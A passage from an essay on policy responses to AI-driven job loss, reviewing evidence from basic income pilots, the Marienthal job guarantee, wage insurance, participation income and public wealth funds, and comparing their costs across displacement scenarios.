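*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 randomised trials with published employment results, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But only four of those trials had at least 500 recipients. In a trial with 100 recipients and 100 people in the comparison group, chance alone would produce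 an employment gap of 10 percentage points or more about one time in seven.

Small programmes can still show what people do with the money. In Brookline, Massachusetts, 53 public housing residents received $750 a month for a year from October 2025. Mureithi (2026), in *Dozens of Brookline public housing residents got $750 a month*, reports that everyone who had been behind on rent caught up. The housing authority also coached the residents, but $9,000 over a year would clearly help with overdue rent.

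In the San Francisco Bay Area, pilot programmes with funding from Google paid people about $1,300 a month for a year. The New York Times reporter Eli Tan followed some of the recipients and described them in the Marketplace interview *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Within three months, one recipient, the mother of a toddler, was also supporting her own mother and sister, so the payment came to $325 a month for each of the four. Other recipients took their children to an amusement park for the first time or ordered whatever they wanted at a restaurant. Tan thought these things "made all the difference", though they would not show up in economic data. Tan does not say that any of these recipients had lost a job to AI.

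### What no trial can show

A trial that pays a thousand people across two large states is too small to change local wages or prices. Donors or existing public funds usually provide the money, so these trials also can't measure how the higher taxes needed for a national basic income would affect work.

Alaska pays all its residents a dividend from the earnings of a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), found that the dividend had not reduced employment, but had raised the share of people working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people want to work less, but that residents' extra spending creates jobs for others. In 2019 the dividend was worth only about $134 a month, less than a seventh of the payment in Texas and Illinois.

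An experiment in the 1970s came closer to showing how employers would respond. For three years, every household in the small Canadian town of Dauphin, Manitoba, could claim a guaranteed income, which shrank as the household's earnings rose. David Calnitsky's *The Employer Response to the Guaranteed Annual Income* (2020) used a survey of local firms and found that the programme pushed up the wages they offered. This supports the view that workers gain bargaining power when all of them have an alternative, but the evidence comes from only one town.

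Dauphin also provides rare evidence of how norms might change. In *Basic Income in a Small Town* (2017), Calnitsky and Jonathan Latner estimated that participation in the labour market fell by 11.3 percentage points, far more than in Texas and Illinois. They attributed nearly 30 percent of the fall to living in a community where everyone was eligible. Working less may be easier when friends and neighbours do the same. Trials that pay scattered individuals don't capture this effect, so they could underestimate how much a universal scheme would reduce work.

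The best evidence on prices comes from another GiveDirectly programme in Kenya, which gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Dennis Egger and colleagues, 2022) found that local prices rose by only about 0.1 percent, even though the money amounted to more than 15 percent of local output. Kenyan shops and workshops could probably serve more customers without much extra cost, but landlords in an American city with too few homes could more easily raise rents.

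A three-year trial cannot show how people would behave if the payments were permanent. A 30-year-old who receives $1,000 a month for three years gets $36,000. If she received it until she was 80, she would get $600,000, and she might reasonably retrain, have children sooner or give up a job she disliked. In Kenya, villagers promised 12 years of payments expanded their businesses more than those promised two, although both groups had received the same amount so far. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, sets out plans to follow the American participants until March 2026. The follow-up could show whether three years of cash has lasting effects, but not how people would respond to a permanent income.

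The effects of cash payments are hardest to test where jobs are scarce. For most of the American trial, employers were short of staff and low-wage workers' pay was rising quickly, so recipients who turned down a job could expect to find another. If automation left too few jobs, a basic income might reduce employment by less, because many people would have no job to turn down. It might also relieve more hardship, because it would replace lost wages instead of adding to them. Conditions in the refugee camps in Bangladesh were closer to this, and cash did much less for people's wellbeing there than paid work did.

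## Job guarantees, wage subsidies and shares in capital

If displaced workers are like the refugees in Bangladesh, governments may need to replace more than their income. A job guarantee is the most direct way to do that.

### A job guarantee in Marienthal

From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service of Lower Austria offered a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. The town includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues studied mass unemployment 90 years earlier. Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the scheme, evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

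Participants first spent about eight weeks in training. They could then take an ordinary job with a wage subsidy or join a new social enterprise, which renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. All jobs paid at least the collectively bargained minimum of about €1,500 a month, which was less than half the town's average wage. People could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who received an offer after the training refused it.

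The researchers matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started work, they compared the two groups:

| Outcome | Early group | Late group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | +€392 |
| Wellbeing (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 | +0.15 |
| Social recognition (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.62 | +0.14 |
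| Social status (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.60 | −0.01 (not significant) |

People in the early group also felt more active. They had somewhat more structure, company and shared purpose in their lives, but these differences could be due to chance. Neither depression nor anxiety clearly improved.

The status result is puzzling, since a job should raise a person's standing, but the promise of a job may already have done so. The late group scored 0.61 for status before starting work, compared with 0.50 among similar unemployed people in nearby towns without the scheme. However, only about a third of the people in those towns answered the survey, and they may not have been typical.

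The trial also cannot separate the effects of work and money, because the early group's income was 44 percent higher. The trial is good evidence that a guaranteed job improves people's lives, but weaker evidence that the job does more than an equal cash payment would.

Kasy and Lehner found no sign that the job guarantee destroyed ordinary jobs or discouraged people from looking for one, as critics of such schemes often expect. Short-term unemployment did not rise, and people in their first nine months out of work found jobs faster than those in comparison towns. Over the whole scheme, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, against 216 for similar people elsewhere. Most of the extra days were in subsidised jobs, but days in unsubsidised jobs also rose, from 169 to 198.

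The employment service spent €1,092 a month on each eligible person, 28 percent more than it spent on similar people in other towns. The extra cost was modest because the Austrian government would otherwise have paid unemployment benefits to most of those eligible. A guarantee would have a higher net cost in a country with less generous benefits. The scheme also had only 112 eligible people, so it can't show whether a government could find useful work for millions.

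### Elster's objection

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?* (1988) that a job created to give someone self-esteem cannot do so. He thought people gain self-esteem from work when they produce something that others value. If the government creates a job for its effect on the worker, it isn't paying for what she produces, and once she realises this she has little reason to be proud. On this view, self-esteem is a by-product, like sleep, which comes more easily to people who aren't trying to fall asleep.

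The objection is strong against jobs that everyone knows are useless. But a job created because someone was unemployed can still produce something useful. When a helper in Gramatneusiedl assists an elderly man with his shopping, the man benefits, whatever the government's motive for hiring the helper.

This help can be worth funding even if the town would not have paid for it without the scheme, because leaving the helper unemployed also costs money. Elster could object that the town would have paid already if it really valued the help. But suppose her job costs €1,700 a month and her benefits would have cost €900. Employing her costs the government only €800 more, so if her work is worth €1,000 a month to residents, the job is worth funding even if she gains nothing from it but her wage. A private employer would have to pay the full €1,700, so he would not hire her.

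The Gramatneusiedl results fit this reply. Participants felt more recognised although they knew that the jobs existed to end long-term unemployment. But the survey measured recognition, which is not quite self-esteem, and the scheme tried to give each person useful work that suited them. Elster's objection could still apply to a larger programme that ran out of useful work. The objection also becomes stronger as machines improve. If a machine could do the helper's work for €100 a month, she would be in much the same position as the receptionist whose employer kept her on out of kindness.

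### State jobs in the Gulf

The Gulf states are a much larger test. According to Chan and colleagues, most of them employed more than 60 percent of their working citizens in the public sector in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 percent.

The happiness of state employees with light workloads seems to be only weak evidence against Elster's argument, which is about self-esteem. Their jobs also offered better pay and more security, so they might have enjoyed them even if they thought the work was pointless. A job reserved for the long-term unemployed might also carry a stigma that a public job doesn't have where most citizens work for the state.

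The Gulf experience is more useful as a warning about pay. Many young citizens have stayed unemployed while waiting for a government job, because private jobs were so much less attractive. Kasy and Lehner describe a model that explains the difference from Gramatneusiedl. In the model, unemployed people search harder the more they expect to gain from an ordinary job. If the guaranteed job is better, they stop searching as they get close to being able to claim it, and nobody who has it wants to leave. A guaranteed job at the minimum wage avoids this problem, but it does little for a clerk who used to earn much more.

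State jobs can also have benefits that take decades to appear. Chan and colleagues cite a study of the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Participation lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 percent, but did not affect their wages or employment in the short run.

### Wage subsidies and wage insurance

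A wage subsidy pays an employer to hire someone, whereas wage insurance goes to the worker. Take a clerk who earned $48,000 a year before software replaced her and can now find work only as a care aide, at $34,000. Wage insurance might cover half of the difference for two years. For the subsidy, suppose the government uses the rates from Gramatneusiedl, paying all of her wage for three months and 66 percent for the next nine. Leaving out taxes, these are the amounts for the first year:

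| | She receives | Government pays | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $34,000 | $0 | $34,000 |
| Wage insurance | $41,000 | $7,000 | $34,000 |
| Wage subsidy | $34,000 | $25,330 | $8,670 |

The subsidy replaces a lost job and brings whatever companionship and purpose the new one offers. It helps most when employers would otherwise reject the worker. If the care agency would have hired the clerk anyway, the government has spent $25,330 without changing the outcome. If the agency hires her instead of another applicant, the subsidy has only changed who is unemployed.

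Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that people lose when they lose a job, but only if they find new work. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, studies an American scheme for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. The scheme covered workers aged 50 and over, so the paper compares people just above and just below that age. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The government recovered the cost because these workers paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits.

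Wage insurance encourages people to accept lower-paid jobs, whereas a basic income makes bad jobs easier to refuse. If the clerk needs $41,000 a year, she would normally turn down the care job, but wage insurance lets her take it. This helps her but could worsen crowding if thousands of other clerks do the same. The existing aides would receive no payment because they hadn't lost their jobs.

Wage insurance also depends on workers being able to find new jobs. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence on it promising, but cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when other jobs are hard to find.

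*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives another argument for wage insurance. In its model, companies automate too much because each one bears only a fraction of the sales lost when the workers it lays off spend less. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a year by automating a job, and the worker's reduced spending costs 20 companies, including that one, $600 each, or $12,000 in total. The company gains $9,400, but the 20 companies together lose $2,000. Wage insurance that replaced half of the worker's lost income would reduce the total loss to $6,000, and the companies together would then gain from automating the job. A basic income would support spending in general but would not change this calculation, since the worker would receive it with or without the job. The model shows that this problem can occur but does not measure how common it is.

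Governments could also subsidise the wages of everyone whose work AI makes less valuable and tax those whose work it makes more valuable. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) examines how to do this without leaving anyone worse off than before AI. If AI raises an engineer's pay from $80,000 to $110,000 and cuts a clerk's from $48,000 to $34,000, a transfer of $14,000 restores the clerk's income and still leaves the engineer $16,000 better off. The tax rate has to rise as AI improves. Governments would also have to decide whose pay AI had raised, which is much harder in practice than in a model.

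### Atkinson's participation income

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed paying people for contributions that earn nothing in the labour market. His participation income, set out in *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), would go to individuals without a means test, like a basic income, but working-age people would have to contribute to society. They could do this through paid work, education, looking for a job, caring for a child or a frail relative, or approved voluntary work. People too ill or disabled to contribute would still qualify. In *Inequality* (2015), he suggested that people might combine activities to make up about 35 hours a week.

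The two women swapped fathers to turn their 30 hours of care a week into paid work. Under Atkinson's scheme, each could instead receive a payment for caring for her own father and adding five hours a week at a food bank. The payment would replace some of the lost income and, unlike a basic income, publicly recognize unpaid work.

Someone would have to decide which contributions count. Caring for a father with dementia clearly should, but cooking for a healthy husband and moderating an online forum are less obvious cases. Officials would then have to check that people did what they claimed. In *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007), Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argued that no version of the scheme could accept many kinds of contribution, enforce its conditions and remain cheap to run all at once. Accepting everyone's word would make the scheme close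 to a basic income with more paperwork, while visiting homes to count hours of care would be expensive and intrusive.

A 35-hour requirement also far exceeds the amount that seems to benefit people psychologically. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers gain little extra from volunteering more than two hours a week. Occasional childcare tends to improve grandparents' mental health, but being a child's main carer can harm it. Paying a daughter for 30 hours of care would recognise her effort, but she would still get no rest. Volunteering might also do less good if people had to do it to pay their rent.

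### Shares in capital

A public wealth fund would give workers a collective claim on the machines that replace them, which none of the policies discussed so far would do. The government would buy shares and other assets, then pay the returns to citizens or use them for public spending. Under universal basic capital, each citizen would own a stake personally. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites Julian Le Grand as a supporter of personal stakes and Giacomo Corneo as a supporter of a public fund, which could share out profits without very high income tax rates.

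Owning capital protects people against a fall in labour's share of income. Suppose a fund owns a tenth of a country's capital and output is $100 billion. If capital receives 40 percent of output, the fund earns $4 billion. If automation raises capital's share to 80 percent, the fund earns $8 billion, while revenue from taxing wages falls sharply.

A large enough fund would be hard to build. Paying someone $1,000 a month would require $300,000 of assets at a return of 4 percent. For 270 million American adults, that is $81 trillion, about two and a half times the country's annual output. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a similar problem in Britain. In the model, public wealth stayed low when the government relied on income tax while automation reduced the revenue from it. When the government also taxed the profits that automation created, it could pay for a safety net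 and build a fund worth more than twice the country's annual output. A government would therefore still need to tax those profits, at least while the fund is growing.

Supporters also think owners have more control over their lives than people who receive benefits do. A parliament can cut a benefit in its next budget, but taking away someone's property is harder. Owners may also be able to vote on how a company is run, sell their shares or borrow against them. This responds to the concern that a few owners of AI could gain enough political power to ignore everyone else.

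How much control people would have depends on who holds the shares. Alaskans don't personally own the state's oil fund. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for their dividend, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he had the power to do so. Personal shares would be safer from a veto, but poor people might have to sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply. A ban on selling would prevent this but would also remove much of the control that makes ownership attractive. A displaced cashier with one vote among 270 million would also have little say.

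A government could make a basic income work more like a dividend without owning any capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests tying it to total output or the amount of capital, so that it would grow with the economy. But a tax on capital could encourage owners to move it abroad, so governments might need to act together. A wealth fund could bring in some of the profits from AI developed elsewhere, because it can own foreign companies.

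A secure dividend would replace lost wages and might give people some political power, but it would not replace the other goods of work.

### How the best policy depends on the scale

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies by their effects on people's agency and welfare, how feasible they are, and how well they would last in different economic scenarios. The scenario matters because some policies become much more expensive as more people lose their jobs. The clerk's figures give a rough idea of the yearly cost in the United States:

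| Share of workers displaced | Wage insurance ($7,000 each) | Guaranteed jobs ($34,000 each) | Basic income ($12,000 for every adult) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $11 billion | $53 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| 20% | $218 billion | $1.1 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| 60% | $653 billion | $3.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

These gross costs leave out the tax recipients would pay, the benefits guaranteed jobs would replace, the value of what workers in those jobs would produce and the cost of supervising them.

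If automation displaces 1 percent of workers, most of them can probably find another job, and wage insurance is cheap. A basic income would cost about 300 times as much and give most of the money to people who hadn't lost their jobs. At 20 percent, wage insurance would fail many people because there would be too few jobs for them, and a job guarantee would be more useful. At 60 percent, the government would have to find useful work for 93 million people in an economy where machines could do most things. Elster's objection would then be hard to answer, and a basic income or shares in capital would be easier to run. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly describes a basic income as expensive but possibly necessary if machines take over all or nearly all work.

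Nobody knows which of these situations to prepare for. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who analysed how different AI scenarios would affect the US federal budget, think policies that work in many of them would be especially valuable. A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, used an automated method to assess 24 policies in scenarios from mild disruption to the end of human labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax at the centre. Such a tax would cost relatively little while most people had wages and would pay out more as people lost their wages, without requiring new laws.

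CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), which tested 79 economic policies in a national survey, warns that some of the policies large enough to meet the challenge will struggle to win public support. Delay would do the most damage to a wealth fund, because it needs years to grow before it can pay out much.
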